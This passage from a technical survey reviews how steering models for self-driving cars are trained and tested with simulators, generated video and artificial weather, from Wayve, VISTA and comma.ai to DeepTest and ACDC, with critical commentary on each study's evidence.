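The 3 kilometres were 12 lengths of the same road and took 18 minutes to drive. If takeovers occurred at random about once per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in 3 kilometres would be e⁻³, or 5%. The test is therefore good evidence that the takeover rate on that road wasn't much above one per kilometre, but it can't distinguish a rate of one per 2 kilometres from one per 2,000.

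The unlabelled training images also came from the road where the team tested the car, so the road's appearance was in-distribution even though the network had no steering examples from there. A stricter test would have used a road missing from both sets of training images.

It is also unclear how much work the method saves. To collect unlabelled images, someone has to drive the car down the road, and a logger can record the steering at the same time with almost no extra effort. The simulator's real advantage is providing examples of recovery from off-centre positions, which are dangerous to record on a real road. The team did not test a network trained on human steering from the same road, so we don't know whether ordinary behaviour cloning would have done as well.

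Bewley and colleagues overstate the case when they write that researchers had previously considered such a transfer infeasible, since ALVINN had already done it on a real path in the 1980s. Their new contribution was learning the link between simulated and real images from unlabelled examples. Futurism's *AV Driver's Ed* exaggerated further by reporting that the car had learned to drive "exclusively using a simulation", although the network had trained on nearly as many real images as simulated ones.

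### Randomised simulators

Domain randomisation instead tries to prepare the network for real roads without showing it what they look like. Engineers vary the simulator's textures, lighting and camera settings so widely that the real world may look like one more variation. Some also vary physical properties such as friction.

In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019) tested this on a full-size car. They trained ten kinds of model in CARLA, using reinforcement learning that rewarded following a set path. They trained most of the models on images with ten kinds of weather, two levels of graphics quality, and random noise, blur and brightness changes. The team then made more than 400 test drives at 15 to 30 km/h on nine real routes totalling about 2.5 kilometres.

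One model trained with a single kind of weather, low graphics quality and no image changes learned faster in the simulator but was the worst of the ten on real roads. Randomising the car's steering response and delays didn't help. Two models trained this way drove poorly, possibly because the variations did not match the real car's behaviour.

The system used real-world information as well as simulation. Most models received the camera image and a second image that showed which parts of the scene were road, lane markings or anything else. The network that produced this second image was trained partly on labelled real images. The team had also built simulated maps of about half the test routes.

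Two of their failures show that variety in one aspect of training doesn't make up for a gap in another. CARLA's first two towns have only double lines, and models trained there ignored single lines in real footage, whatever weather they had trained in. The team fixed this by adding maps with single lines. In the other failure, an error in the reward made the simulated car drive over a kerb at one bend, and the real car did the same at the corresponding real bend.

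In *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control* (2020), randomisation also made a small robot's driving more reliable. A robot trained without it still drove reasonably well in good light with nothing distracting beside the road.

In *Imitation Learning for Generalizable Self-Driving Policy with Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Lőrincz, Szemenyei and Moni (2022) compared randomisation with image translation of the kind Wayve used. They tested both on Duckietown, a model road system made of tiles. Both methods kept the robot on the road for the full 60 seconds, and it covered an average of 20 tiles with randomisation and 18.5 with translation. Without either method, it left the road almost at once. The difference of 1.5 tiles means very little, because each average comes from only two runs and the team tuned the robot's speed separately for each method.

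### Giving the driving network only the shape of the road

Eight months before Wayve's paper, *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (Müller, Koltun and colleagues, 2018) described a third approach, which removes most of the difference in appearance between simulated and real roads before the image reaches the driving network. A first network labels every pixel as "road" or "not road". A second network takes this two-colour image and a turn command, and outputs the directions of two points for the vehicle to drive through, 5 and 20 metres ahead. A conventional controller then sets the steering and throttle.

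The first network trained on Cityscapes, a public set of labelled street images from dozens of real cities. The second learned from 28 hours of driving in CARLA's Town 1, in one kind of weather and without traffic. Its training input was the first network's output instead of the simulator's perfect labels, so it learned to handle the first network's mistakes.

The team tested the system on a one-fifth-scale truck. It reached the end of the street in 9 of 11 trials of 10 to 50 metres, and in all 11 when the team also made random changes to the training images. Networks that worked directly from colour images succeeded in at most 3 trials, even when they had trained in 12 kinds of weather.

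The best version also drove three longer routes with turns.

| Route | Length | Turns missed at first attempt | Infractions that needed a person | Milder infractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 km | 1 of 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.7 km | 1 of 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.1 km | 2 of 8 | 1 | 5 |

These tests were more varied than Wayve's rural one because they covered two continents and included wet and snowy roads, but the vehicle was much smaller and several trials were very short.

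The method depends heavily on real labels for the first network. Müller and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true road areas on a scale from 0 to 100. A version trained on simulated images scored 97.5 in the simulator but only 56.7 on real images. The Cityscapes version scored 92.2 in the simulator and 87.4 on real images. The driving network could learn entirely in simulation because the first network had already learned to recognize real roads.

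The two-colour picture also leaves out lane markings, traffic lights and signs, and it shows other vehicles only as gaps in the road. A small truck can follow a quiet street without these details, but a car in traffic needs many of them, and the first network would have to recognise each one correctly in new conditions.

### Whether a simulated test predicts a physical one

Engineers also use simulators to test models, but a model may drive well in the simulator and badly on the road. Osiński and colleagues found that among models that drove decently, scores in CARLA were "a poor predictor of real-world performance". The average steering error on recordings of a human driver was more clearly related to real-world performance, though the relationship was statistically weak. The Wayve table would suggest the opposite, but both comparisons involve only a handful of models.

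In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella studied the question under much more controlled conditions. They used a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car, on an indoor track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. They also built a close copy of the car, camera and track in a simulator. The steering networks DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch each learned from 30 laps of human driving.

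The team trained each design twice, once on simulated laps and once on physical laps. The experiment therefore measures whether engineers can predict how the physical version of a system will behave by testing the simulated version. It doesn't show whether a model trained in a simulator can drive a real car.

The physical car had no sensor for its position on the track. To estimate that position, the team translated simulated images into real-looking ones, much as Wayve had done, and trained a network to predict the car's distance from the centre line. On real images with known positions, the network's average error was 2.3 centimetres.

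Each version then drove 50 laps without leaving the track. For all three designs, the distribution of steering angles did not differ statistically significantly between the simulator and the physical track. Lane position did, though the difference was negligible for Epoch, small for DAVE-2 and large for Chauffeur. The physical cars drove less smoothly and corrected their steering more often. The networks' uncertainty, measured with dropout, was also higher on the physical track, but the difference was large only for Epoch.

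The match in steering angles is unsurprising because any car that completes the same track has to make roughly the same turns. The distribution of angles also doesn't show when each one occurred, so two cars can have the same distribution but take different paths if one turns a moment late. Stocco and colleagues suggest that image noise and the delay between a command and the wheels' response caused the differences in position.

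They then distorted the camera images while the cars drove, using 19 kinds of distortion at five strengths. The table shows the total results for the three designs, with one lap per setting in each environment.

| Distortion | Laps completed cleanly, simulator | Laps completed cleanly, physical track |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 15 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| Blur | 21 of 75 | 13 of 75 |
| Artificial weather | 4 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
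| Brightness, contrast and colour | 18 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Lower resolution | 30 of 45 | 35 of 45 |
| All | 88 of 285 | 79 of 285 |

The totals are close, but the gap between simulated and physical results varies widely by distortion. Changes in brightness, contrast and colour did much more harm on the physical track than in the simulator, while low resolution did somewhat less. The team also scored how badly each lap went, from 0 for a clean lap to 15 for leaving the track for good in its first section. The simulated and physical scores were the same for 58% of the settings. The physical lap was worse in 27% and the simulated lap in 15%.

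The results were reversed for adversarial examples, which are images with small calculated changes meant to make a network steer wrongly. The simulated car did worse in 16 of 36 settings, and the scores were equal in the other 20. Real images vary from moment to moment, which may interfere with such precise changes.

Uncertainty in the simulator still helped to predict failures, even though its values did not carry over to the physical track. The paper analyses 86 settings in which the simulated lap went well, and in 25 of them the physical car left the track. If the team had run physical tests on only the half with the highest simulated uncertainty, they would have found 21 of the 25 failures. Missing four failures in exchange for about half as many physical tests may be acceptable for a toy car but would need much more thought for a real one.

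### Simulated data for real benchmarks in 2025

More recent work often uses simulated images to supplement real driving data. In December 2025, for example, Nguyen and colleagues trained a camera-only version of TransFuser v6 on real recordings, with and without additional images from the CARLA simulator.

They tested it on both versions of NAVSIM and on the Waymo end-to-end benchmark. The Waymo benchmark uses real scenes chosen for rare and dangerous events and scores a five-second plan against human ratings. The first row below gives results for a network that receives the car's own motion but no images.

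| Training | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Waymo end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camera | 65.6 | 12.7 | 7.31 |
| Real data only | 85.4 | 28.3 | 7.51 |
| Real and simulated data | 86.4 | 31.4 | 7.76 |
| Reference driver | 94.5 | 51.3 | 8.10 |

The reference is a human driver, except on NAVSIM v2, where it is a planner with access to the true state of the scene. The simulated data closed 11% of the remaining gap to the reference on NAVSIM v1, 13% on NAVSIM v2 and 42% on the Waymo benchmark. The Waymo percentage is large partly because the scores on that benchmark are close together. Even the network without a camera was within 0.8 points of the human driver.

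The gains are averages over three training runs and are consistent across the benchmarks, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But they were measured on benchmarks, without driving a car, and Nguyen and colleagues leave it to future work to show a benefit in closed-loop driving on real roads.

They also used CARLA only to teach the model to recognise what is in an image, and left out the simulated expert's driving because it drives in a different style from the humans in the real recordings. The gains are therefore evidence that simulated images can improve a model's perception of real scenes, but not that steering learned in a simulator works on a real road.

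## Simulators built from recorded footage: VISTA and comma.ai's world model

CARLA's streets look artificial because designers drew them. Another kind of simulator starts from video of a real drive, so the road surface, trees and shadows look right. But the video contains only the views along the human driver's path. If a steering model turns left where the human went straight, the simulator has to create a view that nobody filmed. It can redraw a recorded frame from the new position or use a neural network to generate a new one.

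### One simulation step in VISTA

Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation*, introduced VISTA, a simulator from MIT that redraws recorded frames. One step works as follows:

1. The steering model receives an image and outputs a curvature κ, the inverse of the turning radius. At speed v, over a time Δt, the simulated car turns by Δθ = vΔtκ. It moves (1 − cos Δθ)/κ sideways and (sin Δθ)/κ forwards.
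2. VISTA makes the same calculation for the human's recorded drive and subtracts the two results. This gives the simulated car's distance and angle from the human's path.
3. VISTA picks the recorded frame closest to the simulated car, and a depth network estimates how far away each pixel is.
4. VISTA places every pixel at its estimated position in three dimensions, moves the viewpoint, and projects the pixels back onto a flat image. It fills any holes from neighbouring pixels. The result is the model's next input.

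Suppose the human drove straight at 10 metres per second, but the model steers with a curvature of 0.02. After 0.1 seconds, the car has travelled a metre, turned 1.1 degrees and moved 1 centimetre sideways. If the model keeps steering this way for a second, the car ends up a metre off the human's path and points 11 degrees away from it.

Moving the camera one metre sideways shifts an object 5 metres away by about 11 degrees in its view, but an object 50 metres away by only about 1 degree. VISTA therefore needs the depth of each pixel, which DAVE-2's flat-ground warp did not use.

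VISTA can redraw views up to 1.5 metres and 15 degrees from the recorded ones. That is enough for lane keeping, since a car usually has less than a metre of free space in its lane.

The model was trained with reinforcement learning. It earned a point for every step it stayed within a metre of the human driver's path, and the drive ended when it went further. It never received the driver's steering commands. Amini and colleagues say it learned without prior knowledge of human driving, which is slightly overstated because the driver's path defined the middle of the lane.

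### VISTA's road test

The team tested the trained models in a Toyota Prius at 20 km/h on more than 3 kilometres of rural road. The roads had no clear edges or lanes, plants grew in the cracks, and trees cast strong shadows. None of the training data came from this area. The team trained each kind of model three times and tested every version on all the roads. A safety driver took over whenever the car left its lane.

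Models trained only in CARLA did not transfer. When the simulator's weather, sunlight and colours were randomised, a CARLA-trained model needed a takeover every 220 metres. A model trained by Wayve's method, on labelled CARLA images and unlabelled real ones, needed one every 700 metres. A model trained by behaviour cloning on real recordings, with artificial side-camera views, did better than either but still needed some takeovers, while the VISTA model needed none in more than 10 kilometres.

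At one takeover per 700 metres, 10 kilometres would have produced about 14 takeovers, so luck can't explain the difference. Wayve's method did worse in the MIT test, where the roads were new to it, than in Wayve's own test, where the unlabelled training images came from the test road.

At 15 places, the team then started the car off-centre or at an angle and gave it five seconds to return to the middle of its lane. On average, the VISTA model recovered more than twice as often as the behaviour-cloning model, the next best. Its advantage was smaller, about 30%, when the car started to one side of the lane. Starting at an angle was harder for every model because it left less room for error.

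These results support the idea that practising recovery helps on real roads. They don't show how much of the benefit came from the simulator, since the VISTA model also learned by reinforcement learning and the behaviour-cloning model did not. The test also covered only lane keeping at low speed. VISTA could not yet change how other cars moved, so the model could not learn how they would respond to it. *VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adds lidar and event cameras, which register changes in brightness, and reports that models trained with each type of sensor also transferred to a full-size car.

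### Shortcuts in redrawn images

The driver-assistance company comma.ai has used the same principle to train openpilot. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) calls it reprojective simulation and describes its faults. Depth estimates are noisy, and the simulator has to fill in whatever was hidden in the original frame. The redrawn scene is also static, so if the simulated car swerves towards another car, the other car doesn't react. The faults grow with distance from the recorded position, so the company usually keeps the simulated car within 4 metres of it.

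A more serious problem is that the faults in the redrawn frames can reveal the correct steering. Suppose the simulated car is half a metre too far left, and redrawing the frame from there leaves a smear beside every tree. The network should steer right, and it can learn to do so from the smear without looking at the lane. The same kind of shortcut made NVIDIA's networks drive less steadily on real roads.

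comma.ai's remedy is to limit how much information the image encoder can pass to the part of the network that steers. During training, random noise is added to the encoder's output so that only about 700 bits get through. The capacity of each output number is ½ log₂(1 + S), where S is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. If S is 3, each number carries one bit, and 700 numbers use up the allowance. The hope is that the network will spend its few bits on the road rather than on smears. Goff and colleagues give no results without the limit, so it is unclear how well this works.

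### Learning inside generated video

comma.ai's alternative is a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will show next from what it has shown so far and how the car moves. The main version has 500 million adjustable weights and learned from 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours. It produces five small frames a second.

In each step, the driving model receives the latest frames and chooses a curvature and an acceleration. A separate vehicle model, which includes effects such as wind and delayed steering, calculates the car's new position. The world model then turns random noise into a frame for that position in 15 rounds of refinement.

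The driving model also needs correct actions to learn from. The world model therefore receives one second of the real recording from a few seconds later, and has to generate a drive that ends there. If the simulated car has drifted, a human-like path to that later moment leads back to the lane. The world model predicts this path as well as the images, and the driving model learns to copy the first action on it. This resembles DAgger, except that the correct actions come from a network given future footage instead of a human expert.

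The generated views aren't fully accurate. When the team forced the simulated car half a metre to one side over five seconds, the video showed a smaller shift on average across 1,500 runs. So when a model trains in this simulator, its mistakes look slightly milder than they are.

Goff and colleagues compared three versions of the driving model. One was trained only on recordings, one in the reprojective simulator, and one in the world model. They ran the driving tests in MetaDrive, a hand-built simulator.

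| Test | Recordings only | Reprojection | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Offline path error | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The version with the lowest offline error drove by far the worst, as in the offline studies described earlier. Practicing in a simulator improved the driving, but the type of simulator hardly mattered in these simple tests.

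The company then released the two versions trained in simulation to 500 openpilot users and collected data for about two months. Users had openpilot switched on for 48.1% of the distance and 27.6% of the time with the reprojection version, compared with 52.5% and 29.9% with the world-model version.

This shows that people will use a steering model trained in generated video, which is more than most simulator studies show. But it is weak evidence about how well the model drives. A driver may switch openpilot off because of the road or the traffic, and the figures don't count dangerous moments. The models controlled only the steering, while conventional cruise control set the speed. comma.ai did not report separate results for night or rain.

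Later work on openpilot has gone back to testing in simulators. *Lao Siji* collects its practice drives in AlpaSim, which renders reconstructed real scenes, and tests the adapted model there and in two other simulators of the same kind. Testing in the other two helps show whether the model has merely learned AlpaSim's quirks, but it doesn't replace a road test.

### Repairing models that score well offline

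Simulated driving in a reconstructed scene can also improve an existing driving model. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this approach to improve UniAD, VAD and Latent TransFuser without changing the original networks.

Their simulator, HUGSIM, uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a very large number of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until pictures of them match the recorded frames, and can then draw the street from other positions.

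Lin and colleagues let each model plan a path, then rotated, warped and slightly randomised that path to get alternatives. The simulator followed and scored these alternatives. The team kept the best ones and discarded any that strayed too far from the recorded drive, where the images become unreliable.

Two extra networks were trained on these drives. An adapter proposes corrections to the original model's path. A value model predicts how well each corrected path will turn out over the following seconds by adding up predictions for route following, lane position, collisions and speed. In the main tests, the adapter proposed 20 corrections at a time, and the car followed the corrected path with the highest predicted value.

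The closed-loop score below, which runs from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a measure of safe and comfortable driving. Each cell shows the score before and after adaptation.

| Model | Singapore, training scenes | Boston, new scenes | Scenes with a dangerous road user |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 19.4 → 66.4 | 22.2 → 60.9 | 4.5 → 70.4 |
| VAD | 31.9 → 67.0 | 29.3 → 61.2 | 16.0 → 74.7 |
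| Latent TransFuser | 46.7 → 60.0 | 41.9 → 57.0 | 24.2 → 56.3 |

UniAD and VAD did well in offline tests on nuScenes, but on their own they completed only 39% and 50% of the route in the Singapore scenes. A network without camera input, of the type that had matched them offline, completed 13%.

UniAD's score in Boston depended mostly on the value model. The score was 60.9 with or without the adapter, but fell to 5.1 when the team removed both the adapter and the route-following prediction. The adapter helped more in the dangerous scenes, where it raised route completion by about 20%.

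Boston was probably new only to the two added networks, because UniAD and VAD normally train on nuScenes, which includes both cities. There were only ten dangerous scenes, and much of the gain in them came from completing more of the route. UniAD's collision measure barely changed, from 76.2 to 76.8, while its route completion rose from 11% to 95%. Lin and colleagues note that HUGSIM sometimes reports collisions that didn't happen, so the collision measure is hard to interpret.

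The adapted models were also trained and tested in the same simulator. Lin and colleagues checked HUGSIM by giving three driving models both real and reconstructed images of the same scenes, and the path errors were very close. *DecoupleGS* (2026) found a larger difference, with UniAD's average error rising 24%, from 0.76 metres on real images to 0.94 on HUGSIM's. That paper presents a competing simulator, but its figure is a reason not to treat HUGSIM's images as equivalent to a camera's. Neither study tested the adapted models in a real car.

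### Do generated tests agree with road tests?

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) provides one of the few direct comparisons between simulator results and road tests. The car maker's team tested six versions of its driving model in generated video and in real vehicles. The correlation between the two sets of results was −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for braking too late. The minus signs presumably mean that a high score is good in one test and bad in the other. The team says the simulator and the road tests ranked the six versions in the same order.

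This is encouraging, but with only six versions, a correlation of 0.84 is compatible, by the usual approximation, with a true value between about 0.1 and 0.98. The versions may also be quite similar to each other. Xiaomi built both the simulator and the driving model, and doesn't report distances or weather for the road tests. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar models may misrank a model that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated images.

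Even a simulator that ranks models correctly may give a wrong estimate of how often they will run into problems. *DriveOddsBench* (2026) tested whether events occur as often in generated futures as they would in reality. Each of 11 video generators produced 16 futures for each of 200 real driving scenes, for a total of 35,200.

If the generated futures were realistic in this sense, the real outcome would be equally likely to take any of the 17 places when ranked with the 16 generated ones. For example, the real gap to the car in front would be smaller or larger than all the generated gaps in 2 of 17 scenes, or 12%. None of the 11 generators passed the test, and all of them underestimated the uncertainty. A car tested in such a world may meet too few surprises, such as a driver who brakes much harder than expected.

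### Night in the recording and night from a generator

Redrawing a frame from a new viewpoint helps with the shift that a car's own errors cause, but it doesn't change the lighting. To turn a sunlit road into a night one, the simulator would have to remove the sunlight, add headlights and work out how every surface reflects them. Goff and colleagues say that reprojection can't calculate such effects and that even frames recorded at night show obvious lighting errors after a small change in viewpoint.

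VISTA's users therefore got variety by recording in different conditions. Amini and colleagues collected about an hour of driving for each condition. Their models learned more slowly at night than by day, but about as quickly in rain as on dry roads, despite puddles and drops on the lens. They made these comparisons in the simulator, and the paper reports no road test at night or in rain. *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies* (2023) likewise used about two hours of recordings from different seasons, weather and times of day. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) reports that changing from day to night in VISTA cut success by about 31%.

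A video generator can draw on more than one recording, so it can learn what darkness looks like on one street and apply it to another. Xiaomi's team trained its generator on recordings from several seasons and times of day, and on artificial clips with other weather and lighting. In one nine-second example of driving on a snowy road at night, the road stays snowy and the traffic moves plausibly, but this is a sample, not a measurement of accuracy. The generator may still get details wrong that matter to a steering model, such as how far the headlights reach or how visible a lane marking is under thin snow. It also needs night recordings to learn from, so a gap in the driving model's training data may become a gap in the generator's.

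Other developers make stronger claims. Waymo (2026) says that simulating "impossible" scenes prepares its cars for rare events. One such scene is snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026). Autonomous Vehicle International reports Wayve's claim that early tests in its generator, GAIA-3, closely match real driving results. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes training a driving model through interaction with a generated world. It reports that internal road testers noticed improvements in the model's driving, but gives no figures.

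A fairly simple and convincing test would be to train one model on daytime recordings and another on the same recordings plus generated night scenes, then drive both on real roads after dark. There seems to be no published test of this kind, either for night driving or for generated streets in an unfamiliar city, so the claim that generated conditions can replace recorded ones still rests mainly on the developers' word. According to EVMagz, Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to find out whether generators such as GAIA-3 are good enough for formal safety evaluation.

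## Rain, fog and darkness in camera images: DeepTest and ACDC

Weather and darkness can make a steering model fail because the road looks unlike anything in the training images, or because the camera didn't record details the model needs. Training on more bad-weather images helps with the first problem, but it can't restore a lane marking that is missing from the image.

### What each condition does to an image

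Fog consists of tiny water droplets that scatter light. Part of the light from an object never reaches the camera, and the droplets send daylight into the camera that didn't come from the object. The standard formula for the recorded brightness I is

I = J · exp(−βd) + A · (1 − exp(−βd))

J is the object's brightness in clear air, d is its distance in metres, A is the brightness of the fog itself, and β is the share of light that the fog scatters per metre. Visibility usually means the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility in metres. A visibility of 100 metres gives a β of about 0.03.

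At 50 metres, exp(−0.03 × 50) is 0.22, so an object keeps about 22% of its contrast. Suppose a dark car has a brightness of 50 on the camera's scale of 0 to 255, the wall behind it has 150, and the fog has 200. The fog raises the car to 167 and the wall to 189, which shrinks the difference from 100 to 22. An object 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast. The camera on a slow car in fog can therefore pick up the road just ahead but will pick up the next bend late.

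Drops on a windscreen act as small lenses that blur or displace whatever is behind them. A wet road reflects the sky and other cars' headlights, and these reflections can be brighter than the lane markings. Snow hides the markings and gives the road and the pavement the same colour.

The main problem at night is noise. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N. That variation is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the image, since a car at 50 km/h moves 46 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second.

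Glare, by contrast, comes from too much light. A pixel can't record more than its maximum value, usually 255. If low sun makes both a white line and the wet asphalt around it brighter than that limit, the camera records both as 255 and the line disappears.

### Lost information and unfamiliar appearance

At 50 metres, the car looks strange in the fog, but the image still contains it. A program that knew β, d and A could subtract the added haze and divide by 0.22, which would restore the contrast but also make the camera's noise 4.5 times as strong. At 200 metres, the same difference of 100 shrinks to 0.25. A camera that records whole numbers will then usually give the car and the wall the same value, and when it does, no network can use that image to tell them apart.

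More generally, if two scenes that require different steering produce the same image, a network that receives only the image can steer correctly in at most one of them. A network may still drive well if other information indicates the correct steering. For example, tyre tracks in snow may show where the lane is, and earlier video frames may show a sign that a raindrop now covers.

Retraining the model on images from the bad condition is the simplest way to separate the two causes. If its error falls to the clear-weather level, the images contained enough information. If part of the gap remains, the images may lack the information, or the network or the new training set may be too small.

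If adding radar improves driving much more in fog than in clear weather, the camera was probably missing something in the fog. The comparison with clear weather is necessary because radar measures some things that a camera doesn't measure in any weather.

*VLM-CASE* (2026) notes that rain, fog and snow also weaken and scatter lidar and radar signals, although combining sensors can keep detection working in fog and rain. It adds that bad weather limits what a car can physically do. According to the field tests it cites, these physical limits and the loss of information are a principal barrier to taking self-driving cars beyond a fair-weather operational design domain (the roads, weather, light and speeds in which a driving system is designed to work). When the missing information can't be recovered, the sensible response is to slow down or stop, which a model that controls only steering cannot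 do.

### DeepTest: artificial rain and fog

Collecting test images in every kind of weather is expensive, so some researchers edit existing images instead. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied nine kinds of change, including rain, fog, blur, brightness and contrast, to recordings from Udacity's self-driving car challenge. They tested the models Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in that challenge.

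Nobody had driven through the artificial fog, so there was no recorded steering to compare with. The team assumed that the right steering angle stays about the same when only the weather changes, because the road has not moved. Software testers call this kind of rule a metamorphic relation. The team counted an output as an error if

(θ̂ − θₜ)² > λ · MSE

Here θ̂ is the human's steering on the original image and θₜ is the model's steering on the edited one. MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original images, and λ sets how lenient the test is.

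Chauffeur's MSE was 0.06, so with λ = 5 the test reports a mistake only when the squared error exceeds 0.30, which means the steering is off by more than 0.55. On the team's scale, 1 stands for 25 degrees, so at this setting the test catches only large mistakes, of more than about 14 degrees. Because the limit depends on each model's MSE, a more accurate model gets a stricter one.

The number of errors depends heavily on λ, especially for rain. These are the totals for the three models.

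| λ | Errors in fog | Errors in rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 |

With λ = 5 and all the other changes included, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors. Tian and colleagues looked through them and judged 130 to be false alarms, where the model's steering was safe. Most of the errors seem to come from the edits, since the models had steered fairly accurately on the original images.

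Fog caused far more errors than rain in total, mainly because of one model, Rambo, which made 4,112 of the 4,448 fog errors. Chauffeur did worse in rain, making 650 of the 741 rain errors and only 201 errors in fog. Rambo's input is the difference between consecutive images, so it may have done badly in fog because fog shrinks differences in brightness. Because the frames come from continuous video, one misjudged bend can add dozens of errors to the count.

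The team then retrained Epoch with some of the artificial images. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and it also fell slightly on the original images, from 0.10 to 0.09. However, the team chose 66% of the edited images at random for training and tested on the rest, so about 88% of the test frames were next to a training frame in the recording. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the weather was merely unfamiliar. It shows that Epoch learned to handle these filters on this drive, but little about how it would perform on a new road in real fog.

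### Whether artificial weather can replace real weather

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their rain and fog may not match anything in reality, because real images depend on the position of the sun and the size and angle of the drops. They made both effects with Photoshop filters, which don't account for how far away each part of the scene is. Real fog hides distant objects more than nearby ones, so a filter that covers the whole image evenly hides too much of the nearby road or too little of the distant road.

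The brightness settings listed in the paper only make images brighter, so they do not test darkness. Lowering the brightness would not have simulated night convincingly either, because it does not add noise or headlights.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (July 2026), Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco trained a network similar to DAVE-2 on 150 drives along a 450-metre public street with three bends, parked cars and no lane markings. They first applied artificial changes, including simulated weather, to a recording of the street and measured how much the network's steering changed. They then applied the same changes to the live camera images while the network steered a Volkswagen Passat along the street at 20 km/h.

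Each change came in five strengths. The team started with the strongest and tried weaker ones only after a failure. The middle column gives the mean squared change in the steering-wheel angle, in radians squared, averaged over the five strengths.

| Artificial change | Steering change on recording | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | completed only at the weakest strength |
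| Sun glare | 1.27 | steered too little in bends at strengths 3 to 5 |
| Frost | 1.11 | completed only at the weakest strength |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | completed at full strength |
| Darkening | 0.56 | failed only at full strength |
| Smoke | 0.40 | failed only at full strength |
| Blur as if through rough glass | 0.23 | steered too much at strengths 3 to 5 |
| Snow | 0.21 | completed at full strength |

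Steering changes on the recording predicted fairly well how snowflakes and glare would affect the car's driving. But raindrops changed the steering on the recording more than three times as much as glass blur did, even though the car completed the route with raindrops and failed with the blur. Offline tests with artificial weather therefore don't reliably predict driving failures, the same weakness described earlier for offline tests of ordinary driving.

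The road results don't include rain and fog, the two conditions for which *DeepTest* is best known, because those effects took too long to compute. The camera delivers an image every 33 milliseconds, but the rain effect took about 40 milliseconds per image and the fog effect took 288.

The team also tested whether artificial weather helps training. They made one altered copy of each training image, choosing the change and its strength at random, and trained the network on the originals and the copies. Both versions of the network then drove the full street with mud on the windscreen, with raindrops, in glare, on a wet road and under heavy cloud, three times each. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that the network trained on altered images was more robust in conditions such as rain and glare and drove as well as before in ordinary conditions.

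This is better evidence than the retrained Epoch provides, because the weather was real and the network controlled a car. It also suggests that much of the original network's trouble came from images that looked unfamiliar, since training on altered copies of the same recordings can't recover details that a wet windscreen hides. But the training and test drives used the same 450 metres of street, and the conditions did not include night, fog or falling snow.

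### ACDC: 4,006 real images

Measuring the effect of real weather requires labelled images of it, which are rare. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) found in *ACDC* that only 1,346 of the 10,000 BDD100K images with a label for every pixel showed fog, darkness, rain or snow, and only 23 of those showed fog.

ACDC has 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 of night. The images come from several days of recording in Switzerland, mostly in towns, and only from stretches where the condition was intense. Each recording has only one of the four conditions, so there are no rainy nights. No street appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, which avoids the overlap found in nuScenes.

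The team also drove every route again by day in clear weather and used GPS to match each bad-weather image with a clear one of the same place. Annotators first labelled only what they could recognise with certainty in the bad-weather image. They then used the clear image and the original video to fill in or correct the rest. Labelling an image took 3.3 hours on average.

The pixels that changed between the two stages form a mask of regions that a person could not identify from the single image. This mask measures lost information fairly directly, although a network may detect faint differences that people miss.

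Networks tested on ACDC assign each pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or person. The score for each class is the number of pixels that both the network and the annotators assigned to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigned to it. If the annotators mark 100 pixels as road, and the network marks 90 of those and 20 others as road, its score is 90 / 120, or 75%. The overall score is the average over the classes.

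HRNet, the best of the networks tested in 2021, scored 80.4 when trained and tested on Cityscapes, the set of ordinary street images. The table shows its scores on ACDC. The last row shows how much of the drop from 80.4 disappeared when HRNet trained on ACDC instead.

| Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
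| Share of the drop recovered | 86% | 75% | 92% | 91% | 88% |

Most of the drop was therefore due to unfamiliar images rather than lost information. Night was the hardest condition both before and after retraining. Learning the new conditions did not worsen results in clear weather, since a version trained on both datasets scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC.

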